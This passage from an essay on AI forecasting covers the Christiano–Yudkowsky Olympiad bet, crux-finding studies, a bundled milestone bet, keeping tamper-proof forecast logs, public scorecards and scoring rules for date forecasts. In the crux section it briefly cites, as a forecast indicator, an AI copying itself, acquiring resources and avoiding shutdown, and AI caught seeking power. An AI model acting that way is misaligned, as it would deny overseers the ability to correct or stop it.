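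That July, Google and OpenAI each announced that a language model had solved five of the six problems. Each model scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). The contest's own graders marked Google's proofs, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. Christiano accepted the result and the market resolved to yes.

The wording of the prediction was ambiguous. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano had spoken of an AI built before the contest. If the first success had come in November, they might have disagreed about who had won. Christiano said he would have given the looser version a probability of about 10%.

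Christiano did better on a related prediction, giving a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. Under his rule for identifying the hardest problem, it was problem 6 in 2025, and neither company's model solved it. But Yudkowsky had never given a probability for that claim, so Christiano gained no bits from it.

Christiano wrote in 2022 that a gold medal would be significant evidence that engineering effort and social facts limit take-off more than the slow, smooth scaling-up of machine learning does. It would also support Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict. But Christiano planned a smaller update if the gold came in only some of the four years and without the hardest problem, which is what happened. Under his plan, the probability of a hard take-off is therefore between 30% and 50%, though the plan gives no exact figure.

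Yudkowsky attached no take-off figures to the bet. In a comment on it, he stressed that he had first offered several predictions that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including a four-year doubling of world output. So Yudkowsky had not chosen the bet as a central test of his view. After the result, one reader admitted losing track of which models of AI had led to the disagreement.

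Others disputed whether the medal showed much about AI. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) bases this argument on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five solved problems were rated between 5 and 25, while the unsolved one was rated 50, which Chen calls "brutal". A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 that spring, and a specialised Google system had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The contest happened to have no problem of intermediate difficulty that would have revealed a new ability. Epoch AI concluded that the models had mainly become more reliable.

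*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* puts more weight on how the models reached gold. OpenAI said its model was general-purpose and used no tools, and techniques that work on hard proofs might work elsewhere. Christiano's 8% estimate had instead rested mainly on the possibility that a traditional theorem prover would succeed in a year with a low threshold. A question about the medal alone can't record that difference, so the method needs a separate indicator if it matters to the distant claim.

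### Searching for cruxes

A crux is an indicator whose outcome would bring two disagreeing forecasters closer together. Christiano and Yudkowsky had looked for one in conversation before the Forecasting Research Institute made a more systematic attempt in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes that attempt.

The researchers recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven specialists concerned about AI. The two groups disagreed about whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks they read, argued online and held video calls in which each had to summarise an opponent's view. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

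The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six people in the concerned group who lowered their forecasts, three attributed the change to policy responses to AI, not to the sceptics' arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each side could summarise the other's best arguments well.

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, most of which would resolve by 2030. The researchers turned 33 into questions meant to take about ten minutes each to forecast, and developed four meant to take about an hour each. For every question, participants gave the probability of the event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if it didn't.

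They judged the questions by two measures. The value of information is how much a person can expect the answer to change their own belief. The value of discrimination is how much two people can expect the answer to narrow the gap between their beliefs. A question can do well on the first measure and badly on the second if the answer moves both people in the same direction or drives them further apart.

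The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Moving from the sceptics' 0.12% to the concerned group's 20% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208, or 7.7 bits, and no single event before 2030 is likely to provide that much.

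Percentage points also make the sceptics look less responsive than they are. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who starts at 1% and would go to 3.37% if a crux happened. The sceptic's odds would rise about 3.5-fold, or 1.8 bits, which is more than for the Olympiad medal, but the gap to someone at 25% would narrow by less than three percentage points.

Two people can expect an indicator to narrow the gap between their estimates only if they disagree about how likely the indicator is. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 1% and an opponent puts it at 25%, and both give some event a 20% chance. If the event happens, the sceptic moves to 3% and the opponent to 29%, a gap of 26 points. If it doesn't, they move to 0.5% and 24%, a gap of 23.5 points. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the average gap is still the original 24 points.

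Now suppose the opponent gives the event a 60% chance, and would give the distant claim 35% if the event happened and 10% if it didn't. The gap between the opponent and the sceptic would then be 32 points or 9.5 points respectively. The average gap is 14 points using the sceptic's probabilities for the event and 23 using the opponent's. Both now expect the gap to shrink, although it would widen if the event happened.

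The best indicators were mostly different for the two groups in the study. The concerned participants' were about progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability were poor indicators for both groups. This makes sense because the groups gave almost the same chance (90% and 88%) that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, but disagreed about what would follow.

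Rosenberg and colleagues accept that better cruxes may exist. They also didn't ask how beliefs would change if several surprising events happened together, so all the evidence from this decade could have a larger effect than the 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute remarks that if one question could settle much of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

### Evaluation results that would change a forecast

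METR's 2025 pilot survey, run with the institute, covered a narrower disagreement about whether AI progress would accelerate threefold by 2029. It had only 18 participants, 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. METR also asked them how likely the acceleration would be if AI systems had achieved particular results by 2027.

| Assumed result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
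| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI exceeds human performance on the day-long tasks of RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills | Not significantly informative | Not significantly informative |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More likely than not | Some far more sceptical than the experts |

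Success on the month-long projects would cut the gap from 12 points to 2.5. METR concluded that seeing whether AI can compete with people on such projects would resolve most of the disagreement. That is plausible if AI succeeds, but a failure would probably resolve much less. Since the experts' median hardly rises if AI succeeds, the averaging rule implies that it should hardly fall if AI fails, unless they were already almost sure of success. The superforecasters would presumably drop below 8%, leaving the groups at least as far apart as before. Medians from such small groups need not follow the rule exactly, so METR would have to ask about failure directly to find out.

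RE-Bench failed as an indicator because many participants already expected AI to reach its top scores by 2027 and would not be surprised if it did. One participant also doubted that the test captured the novelty and open-ended planning that research needs.

Even when the experts and superforecasters agreed about acceleration, they disagreed about its consequences. The survey asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median forecast was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration raised both groups' forecasts but did not close the gap. An indicator that is a good crux for one step of an argument can therefore be a poor one for the next.

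### Agreeing on benchmarks and differing on timelines

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Benchmarks produce a number quickly, but that number often can't distinguish between the views of the people who disagree most. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a researcher who has argued that automating all remote work will take decades, can agree on when AI will reach a given score and still have very different timelines. They disagree about what happens after that, including how much work remains before a system that passes tests can do a whole job.

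The invented forecasters A and B, whose medians for the automated coder are about a decade apart, illustrate how much the choice of indicator matters. The table gives invented probabilities for three possible indicators and the bits each outcome would yield.

| Indicator | A | B | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI scores 90% on a named coding benchmark by the end of 2027 | 95% | 90% | 0.08 bits to A | 1 bit to B |
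| In a randomised trial by the end of 2027, experienced programmers finish twice as many real projects with AI as without | 60% | 30% | 1 bit to A | 0.8 bits to B |
| A leading AI company halves its number of human software engineers by the end of 2028 | 20% | 2% | 3.3 bits to A | 0.3 bits to B |

A high score on the benchmark would get press coverage but wouldn't help resolve the dispute. Only a low score would be informative, and neither forecaster expects one. The trial is a much better indicator because either result would be informative. The staff cut is what Rosenberg and colleagues call a red flag, an unlikely event that would greatly change forecasters' views if it happened. It belongs in the record too, but not as the only indicator.

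The staff cut could also happen because the company's revenue fell. If A and B both thought that likely, their probabilities for the cut would be closer together and the event would provide fewer bits of evidence. A benchmark has the same problem if developers train their models to pass it. A high score can then come from practice on similar questions, so it becomes likely on the slow view as well, and the likelihood ratio falls towards 1.

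### A bundle of seven milestones

In April 2022, the researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu combined several indicators into one bet in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They were responding to a post whose author saw a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. They offered to bet up to $1,000, at even odds, that no more than one of seven milestones would happen by 1 January 2026. They also offered a version with a 2030 deadline, at three to one in their favour. Two people accepted the offer.

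By November 2022, Barnett expected to lose. His retrospective went through the milestones one by one and found fault with nearly all of them.

| Milestone | Barnett's later assessment |
|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Guessing alone scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| A single training run using $1 billion of hardware or $10^{30}$ calculations | Another three and a half years of the existing trend would be enough |
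| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems needed only routine methods |
| Over 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass all the tests |
| Gold at the Olympiad, by Christiano's criteria | Christiano had probably overstated the difficulty |
| A robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at nearly human speed | Still probably out of reach by the deadline |
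| A self-driving Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive further than that in a lifetime, so the threshold was low |

Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023 and Besiroglu on 23 December 2023. Barnett didn't think he had technically lost yet, but he expected to, and felt that a win would probably rest on a technicality. The concessions proved right, as two milestones that were enough to lose the bet were later met. The Olympiad gold came in July 2025, and an OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison (2025) said that month that models had already saturated MATH.

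In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett admitted that extrapolating past trends would have predicted a loss for the pair unless progress slowed down a lot. They could have seen this in 2022 by writing down a baseline forecast for each milestone on the day of the offer.

The way they combined the milestones also lowered their chance of winning. If seven independent events each have a 25% chance, the chance that at least two happen is 56%. Someone who bet at even odds against two or more happening could therefore have been more likely to lose than win, even if they were right that each milestone was unlikely. AI progress affects most of the milestones at once, so they are not independent. If they were so closely linked that all seven happened or none did, the chance of at least two happening would be only 25%. Anyone who sets a threshold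 for a group of milestones should state a probability for each milestone and another for reaching the threshold.

For people who wanted to know about short timelines, a more serious objection was that the bet didn't contradict the view it was meant to challenge. To accept the 2030 version, someone had to think the chance of two or more milestones was above 75%. The original author had claimed only a little over 30%, and for a different event. Barnett replied that the milestones fell far short of AGI, so anybody who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance should give the milestones a much higher one. But a critic pointed out that an AI might take over every country while still being unable to wash dishes, in which case the robot milestone could fail without counting against short timelines.

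Barnett didn't treat losing his bet as strong evidence about the distant claim. He had said in 2022 that there was a huge gap between doing well on a handful of benchmarks and reshaping the economy. When an AI did unexpectedly well on MATH, he mostly concluded that MATH was easy, and he brought his median for AGI forward by only a few years. By the time he conceded, his median for AI radically transforming human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047 over two years. When a reader argued that he should now accept the short timelines he had bet against, Barnett refused, citing regulation and war as possible causes of delay.

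That may be a reasonable position, but people who conclude that a test was easy only after an AI has passed it can defend almost any timeline. Barnett was unusually candid about his mistakes, but he didn't say in advance how much losing the bet should change his view, so nobody can tell from its terms.

### Recording the update before the outcome

A later Forecasting Research Institute study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, shows how to fill that gap. Forecasters were asked to state in advance how the results of a randomised trial would change their estimates of biological risk. The trial, run by the company Active Site, tested whether language models help novices do molecular biology in a laboratory. After the forecasters saw the results and one another's forecasts, their risk estimates fell into a notably narrower range. Because they saw both together,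 it is unclear how much of the narrowing was due to the trial.

An individual can do the same with three numbers for each indicator: its probability, the probability of the distant claim if it happens, and the probability of the distant claim if it doesn't. A gives the automated coder a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and gives the programming trial a 60% chance of success. Suppose A would go up to 65% after a success. The averaging rule then fixes the figure after a failure:

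$$\frac{0.50 - 0.60 \times 0.65}{0.40} = 0.275$$

If A can't imagine dropping to 27.5% because of one disappointing trial, 65% was too high. If A would drop only to 44%, A should rise only to 54% after a successful one, which makes the trial a much weaker indicator than it first seemed.

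## Keeping the record over the years

Forecaster A plans to move to 65% if the programming trial succeeds and to 27.5% if it fails. That plan is useful only if readers can find it, unaltered, once the results are out. A record of a claim about 2050 has to remain available through changes of job, computer and website, and it has to be protected from edits the forecaster might make to look good.

### From the first entry to the last keeper

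A record starts with an entry dated the day the forecaster writes it. Later reconstructions are poor substitutes. When the AI Futures Project compiled its authors' old forecasts in January 2026, it found no numbers from Kokotajlo before 2018, although he had been following AI since about 2013. Even his median estimate for 2018 is partly a guess. He had told Metaculus that machines had a 30% chance of matching human intelligence by 2040, which the group thinks "maybe means something like 2070 median".

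The reasons and evidence for a judgement belong in the same entry, because people forget them. Lifland's median for AGI moved from about 2050 in July 2022 to 2038 in January 2024 and 2035 by mid-2024, and he no longer remembers exactly why. He suspects that the first change came from unexpectedly fast progress, such as GPT-4, and the second at least partly from spending time with people who expected AGI soon. His recollection isn't enough to tell how much of the 15-year shift came from evidence and how much from the people around him.

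From then on the log should be append-only, meaning that the forecaster adds entries but never changes or deletes one. Each revision gets a new line with the date, the old and new numbers, the reason, and any change in wording. Memory is unreliable even about simple facts. In one entry of the group's compilation, Kokotajlo recalls joining OpenAI in early 2022, but another entry dates his joining to late 2022 and links it to a drop in his median from 2029 to 2027.

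Someone else should hold a copy, since the owner of a web page can alter it without leaving a trace. When the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions running to 2050 on his blog in January 2018, he counted on copies elsewhere on the internet to keep him honest. It is safer to send the file to a named person and a public web archive on the day of writing, so that the dates on their copies confirm the forecaster's own.

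The record also needs scheduled checks. At each one, the keeper resolves any forecasts that have come due, confirms that the data sources and judges still exist, and asks the forecaster for a current number. The keeper records "no change" too, because otherwise nobody can tell a settled belief from a neglected one. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues tentatively planned to update their forecasts every quarter, but the next update came four and a half months later because other publications had taken priority. That delay did little harm, but a forecaster who writes only when something exciting has happened will leave a log that gives too much weight to exciting months.

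Somebody must also take over when the keeper dies or loses interest. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) repeats his promise to review his predictions every January until 2050, when he will be 95. He wonders whether he will still be coherent at 81. A named deputy with access to the files would make the promise depend less on his health.

### Proving the date of a private forecast

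Some forecasts have to stay private for a while. An employee of an AI company may be relying on confidential results, or a forecaster may want to keep a probability from the judges until they have ruled. A cryptographic hash lets the forecaster prove later that the forecast existed by a certain date.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string that identifies it. One common function, SHA-256, always gives 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. The procedure is:

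1. Write the forecast in a plain text file and add a long string of random characters.
2. Calculate the hash and publish it somewhere that records the date and that the forecaster doesn't control.
3. Keep the file exactly as it is, since even an extra space would break the match.
4. Publish the file on the chosen day, so that anyone can calculate its hash and compare.

The random characters prevent guessing. If the file contained only "Median for the automated coder: 2031", a reader could hash that sentence with every year up to 2100 and see which one matched.

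A matching hash shows that the file existed when the hash was published. It doesn't show that the forecaster believed what was in it, or that there were no other files with contrary forecasts. Ten yes-or-no questions have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible sets of answers. Someone could publish a hash for every set, spread across many accounts, then reveal only the set that turned out to be entirely correct. A milder version of this is to never reveal a file whose forecasts turned out badly.

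To make it harder to withhold bad forecasts, a forecaster can publish the question and the opening date along with the hash, and give the file to a custodian who will release it whatever it contains. The forecaster can also include the previous entry's hash in each new entry, so that altering or removing an old entry breaks the link to the next one. But readers can't tell from the chain whether the forecaster keeps a second one under another name.

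Hash functions also become less secure over time. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same hash under an older function, SHA-1. A forecaster able to do that could prepare two contradictory forecasts and later reveal whichever suited them. Anyone keeping a record for decades should therefore hash the whole log again with a newer function while the old one is still secure.

### Platforms, wagers, personal logs and surveys

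Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus store the wording of the question, the time of each revision and other people's forecasts for comparison. They are worse at preserving what the forecaster had in mind. The platform kept Kokotajlo's 30% forecast on the 2018 question, but not the fact that he read the question as being about something like AI that matches top experts. The question could resolve before such AI existed.

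Public wagers keep a better record of the reasons behind a judgement. A co-founder of the betting site Long Bets, which dates from 2002, explains in *The Million Dollar Long Bet* that one purpose of the site is to record the logic behind predictions. The Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets* require a written argument, a real name and a term of at least two years. For $50, the foundation promises to keep a prediction accessible "in perpetuity". Bettors hand over their stakes at the start, and the foundation decides who won if they die or disagree. The foundation has judged some bets, and its *Long Bets 02013 Update* (2013) reviews three verdicts, including one on whether Russia would come to lead the world in software.

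Long Bets allows only even odds, so a bet there suggests only that one person's probability is above 50% and the other's is below. Two people on the same side of 50% have no reason to bet against each other. Christiano and Yudkowsky, for example, gave the Olympiad gold probabilities of 8% and 16%, so both would have wanted to bet against it.

Friends can manage with simpler arrangements. In *Long Term Bets*, jefftk finds it easiest to confirm a bet by email, and suggests a joint investment account if more money is at stake or the bettors trust each other less. The account helps, but the other person can still disappear.

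A personal log can include doubts and half-formed reasons that no platform collects, but its author decides what goes in. Surveys repeated over the years show how opinion in a field moves, but a series of medians doesn't show who changed their mind and who left the sample. The answers are more useful if researchers can link those given by the same person. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to expect higher benchmark scores, which two separate averages could not have shown.

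Compiling other people's records loses further detail. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts the changing medians of well-known forecasters. It groups their forecasts at four points in time to make the pattern easier to see, so some updates from January 2026 appear under "late 2025". It also notes that a few of the forecasters don't quite share its definition. The chart is good enough to show that most of them moved their forecasts earlier up to 2025, and that everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier again, but it isn't good enough for scoring anyone.

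### How two medians moved

The AI Futures Project's log is among the more informative ones because it includes reasons for most changes. The table shows medians for AGI, defined here as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 (set in December) | Lifland: early results from the group's model, and higher scores than expected on RE-Bench |
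| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo: an argument about the gaps between passing benchmarks and doing real work. Lifland: two versions of the model, discounted for possible errors |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: broad agreement with another researcher's analysis. Lifland: corrections to the model, and signs that AI could slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: progress somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. Lifland: first results from a new model |
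| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Lifland: the new model, with adjustments by hand |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding than expected |

Forecasters' reasons for changing their forecasts vary in quality. When Kokotajlo moved his forecast to 2028 in February 2025, he credited the argument about gaps. He added that he probably found it convincing because events such as a slowdown in pretraining (the first stage of training a model) had already shaped his intuitions. Few forecasters record both the reason they give for a change and what they suspect caused it.

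The April 2026 entry separates new data from new judgement. It uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of coding task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete with a given reliability. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both estimated that it was doubling every 5.5 months. After METR revised its measurements and tested several new models, Kokotajlo changed his estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% reliability time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

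Readers can compare the new doubling times with METR's data, but they can't check how impressed Kokotajlo should have been. That judgement cut the required length to a third, which removes $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ doublings, or about six months at four months each, if the trend stays exponential. His median for the automated coder moved by roughly a year and a half, so perhaps a third of the change came from an impression. Readers could not have made this estimate if Kokotajlo and colleagues had written only "progress was faster than expected".

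A log can also show a forecaster's habits. Lifland's five recorded revisions between 2021 and April 2025 all moved his median earlier, taking it from 2060 to 2031. FutureSearch notes that the direction of the next revision should be unpredictable. A long run in one direction may therefore mean that a forecaster is reacting too slowly, though a few real surprises in a row would look the same. Since April 2025, Lifland has revised his median in both directions.

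In August 2026 the group's forecasts moved only slightly earlier. It had added two ways of predicting when the automated coder would arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on AI companies' revenue. The forecasters admitted that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland had looked at the results of a simplified version before setting some of his inputs. Such admissions are worth recording because agreement between methods is weaker evidence if the forecaster knew what result one of them would give.

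### The new condition of August 2026

The August update also changed the question. From then on, every forecast assumed that progress would be as fast as is technically feasible. The group thought this was more informative than trying to account for the likelihood of various slowdowns.

A change like this can make a forecaster's beliefs appear to move when they haven't. Suppose someone sees a 20% chance of a deliberate slowdown. They give the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. Their probability for what will really happen is

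$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.50$$

If their spring entry gives this figure and their autumn entry assumes no slowdown, the log goes from 50% to 60% although they have learned nothing. If bad results had instead cut their no-slowdown figure from 60% to 50% by autumn, the log would show 50% both times even though they had lost confidence.

To prevent this, the forecaster should record both versions on the day of the change. Better still, they can keep both going, along with the probability that the condition will hold. The two versions may need different treatment. If a treaty halted AI development in 2028, the forecast of what will actually happen would still get a score, while the conditional one would be void.

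Nobody can convert the AI Futures Project's earlier figures in this way, because its forecasters had not all assumed the same condition. Part of any difference between the April and August forecasts could therefore come from the change in condition. The group explained the change openly, but it also edited the old notes to match, so readers need an archived copy to see what the April forecasts were supposed to mean.

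### Two public scorecards

Brooks has kept his scorecard for eight years. It covers his predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, each dated "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, or "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. He marks each as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic when its date arrives. In January 2026 he judged that the predictions had held up pretty well but were a little too optimistic overall.

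The dated comments are most useful where the verdict is debatable. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had something that looked and felt like this in San Francisco. He didn't mark himself wrong, because remote staff help cars that get stuck. That year he added a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like the predicted one but fall short.

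His log gives him some support, though that seems convenient. Years before he needed so strict a standard, Brooks had written in his first review, *Predictions Scorecard* (2019), that driverless meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". A defender of Waymo could still argue that its staff advise the cars rather than drive them, which the 2019 comment doesn't cover.

He scores another of his predictions more generously. He predicted that the next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and says large language models fulfilled it. But these models are a form of deep learning, as his description of them implies. Readers can dispute this score because he kept the prediction's original wording.

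Copying errors can enter even a carefully kept record. Brooks says he has not changed his predictions or their dates since 2018. But in the original post and the 2019 review, he predicted that the first driverless taxi service with fixed stops would come no earlier than 2022, and the 2026 scorecard lists the year as 2021. This is probably a slip, and it doesn't affect his verdict, since he denies that any such service has been truly driverless. Even so, a service that began in 2021 would have refuted the original prediction but not the copied version.

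In mid-2026, Brooks removed the accumulated comments from his tables, judged seven predictions before their dates and left 19 open (Brooks, 2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*). He also relaxed the terms of one open prediction, that driverless taxis will not reach 50 major US cities before 2028, by counting taxi services with remote operators. He announced the change, which makes it easier to prove him wrong, but a scorer should still keep both versions of the prediction.

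The form of Brooks's predictions hides the size of his errors. In 2018 he said that electric cars would reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share was below 8.5% in 2025, so he counts the prediction as accurate, though he also calls himself far too optimistic. If he had given a median date, the record would show how many years off he was.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, works on a much shorter timescale. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses. The forecasters grade their own predictions, but they publish a justification for each verdict and leave the original wording unchanged.

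Their success rate depends on how they count partials, the predictions that were right in direction but failed a stated condition. It is 48% if partials count for nothing, 57% if they count for half and 67% if they count in full. For the ten predictions made in 2025, with two hits and five partials, the figures are 20%, 45% and 70%. Giving half credit for a near miss is close to excusing a prediction because it almost came true. They are stricter about timing. In 2023 they predicted that somebody would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year, and they still count this as a miss although it happened later.

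None of these percentages shows whether the authors were overconfident, because they gave no probabilities. If they thought each prediction had a 50% chance, they should have expected about the 33 full hits they got, but if they thought each had an 80% chance, they should have expected 55. The State of AI Report argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of its predictions concern unlikely events. That is plausible for a prediction such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, but nobody wrote down at the time how unlikely each event seemed.

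### Claiming a record that nobody kept

People who score their own predictions tend to report good results. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. Others can check his count against the list he had published, though they have to guess what probability "high confidence" stood for. Without a published list, it is much easier for forecasters to choose which predictions to count.

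*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, May 2022) accused Yudkowsky of claiming a great forecasting record that he didn't have. Jotto999 argued that such a record requires a person to register forecasts in advance, word them clearly, state them as probabilities and make them often enough to rule out luck. Yudkowsky had mocked Metaculus forecasters for updating slowly in predictable directions, but hadn't published a distribution of his own. He had also said that he came off better than the economist Robin Hanson in their 2008 debate on whether AI would take off suddenly. Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied" after Kokotajlo objected that the quotations contained no such claim.

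Yudkowsky replied that he had made at least one successful prediction. In April 2022, after Metaculus' date for an early form of general AI had moved about five years closer, he asked publicly what the forecast would look like in three more years. Within a month, the date had moved about another five years closer. Eli Tyre, another commenter, answered that if the date had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was merely asking a question, and everyone would have forgotten it. A third commenter, artifex, thought that most Metaculus users would also have expected a five-year move at some point within three years. The date subsequently moved later, from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 in September.

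The old debate with Hanson was just as hard to score, because even with a written record, the result depended on which parts people chose. One commenter recalled Hanson's prediction that AI would learn to use CYC, a hand-built database of facts, well before it could use ordinary human writing, which language models have refuted. Christiano agreed that Yudkowsky had been closer to right about the pace of AI and the value of general methods. But he pointed out that the debate had been about whether a small group could suddenly take over the world, which looked less likely now that AI projects cost billions. Kokotajlo, who had sided with Yudkowsky, accepted that Hanson came out better on those points.

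Yudkowsky's defenders also replied more broadly that public argument is evidence of judgement. Someone who insisted that AGI mattered when most people dismissed it has shown something about their judgement, even if they gave no numerical forecast. Likewise, anyone assessing the chemist Linus Pauling would consider both his discoveries and his bad arguments for huge doses of vitamin C. If only scored forecasts count as a track record, most people hardly have one, and readers must judge them by other evidence.

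This is right but incomplete, because people who already know the outcome can pick the arguments that suit them. A fairer method would be to list every checkable claim from both sides of the debate before judging any of them, then publish the whole list with the verdicts. It could not measure calibration where the debaters gave no probabilities, but it would stop either side from relying on a few favourite quotations.

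Yudkowsky had little formal track record at the time. Jotto999's commenters found two bets he had lost, none he had won, and a Metaculus profile with no resolved predictions. However, his Olympiad bet with Christiano was already in writing, with a probability from each of them.

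## Scoring forecasts of dates, before and after the event

Christiano and Yudkowsky each gave a single probability in the Olympiad bet, so their forecasts can be compared using one Brier score each. A forecast of a date spreads its probability over decades, so scoring it requires a rule that uses the whole distribution. That rule usually has to work before the event has happened.

### Three scores for a date

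The simplest method treats each date in the forecast as a separate yes-or-no question and averages the Brier scores. Forecasters A and B gave probabilities that the automated coder would arrive by the end of 2027, 2028, 2030, 2035 and 2050. Suppose it arrives in mid-2029. The outcome is then 0 for the first two dates and 1 for the other three, so A's mean score is

$$\frac{0.10^2 + 0.30^2 + (1-0.50)^2 + (1-0.75)^2 + (1-0.90)^2}{5} = 0.0845$$

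B's score is 0.2296, which is much worse. More than 60% of B's penalty comes from the 15% probability of arrival by the end of 2030.

Each of the five parts is a proper score, so the average is proper too. It also gives some credit for near misses, but how much depends on how the dates are spaced. Someone who had been certain of 2028 would have missed by about a year and been wrong about one date. Someone certain of 2040 would have missed by about eleven years but been wrong about two dates, so the penalty would be only twice as large.

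The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) avoids this problem by using every moment instead of a few chosen dates. *Countdown Regression* (2018), a paper on predicting when events will happen, gives the standard formula. If $F(t)$ is the probability of arrival by time $t$, and the event happens at time $y$, the score is

$$\int \left(F(t) - \mathbf{1}\{t \ge y\}\right)^2 dt$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{t \ge y\}$ is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. The score is in years. If a forecaster is certain of one date, the squared gap is 1 between that date and the real one and 0 elsewhere, so the score is the number of years by which the forecast was wrong. Joining each forecaster's stated points with straight lines, and counting only up to the end of 2050, gives A a score of 1.8 years and B a score of 6.7.

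The CRPS needs a closing date. If A gives a 3% chance that the automated coder never arrives, a gap of 0.03 remains forever after the event, and the area under it is infinite. Ending the calculation at 2100 keeps the area finite. The choice of closing date affects the score because every year has equal weight. The 15 years from 2036 to 2050 contribute 2.9 years to B's score of 6.7 years.

The logarithmic score uses only the probability of the interval in which the event falls. A gave 20% to 2029–2030 and B gave 10%, so in base 2 they score 2.3 and 3.3 bits, and A leads by one bit. Forecasters get no credit for being close, so one who put 60% on 2028 and 1% on 2029–2030 would score 6.6 bits, as badly as one who gave the same 1% and put everything else after 2050. All the forecasters must use the same intervals, since a wider one is easier to hit.

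| Automated coder arrives | A's mean Brier score | B's mean Brier score | Lead on the logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2027 | 0.325 | 0.602 | A by 2.3 bits |
| In 2028 | 0.165 | 0.410 | A by 2.7 bits |
| 2029–2030 | 0.085 | 0.230 | A by 1 bit |
| 2031–2035 | 0.085 | 0.090 | Tie |
| 2036–2050 | 0.185 | 0.050 | B by 1.2 bits |
| Later or never | 0.345 | 0.150 | B by 1.3 bits |

The Brier score and the CRPS suit readers who care how many years off a forecast was. The logarithmic score suits readers who want to know how much to trust one forecaster over another in future, because the difference between their scores measures the evidence in bits. Its penalty for overconfidence has no upper limit, so Metaculus restricts yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, according to its *Scores FAQ*. Metaculus prefers the logarithmic score to the Brier score because it is more sensitive to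 probabilities below 10% or above 90%, where many of the most consequential events lie.

### Before the event

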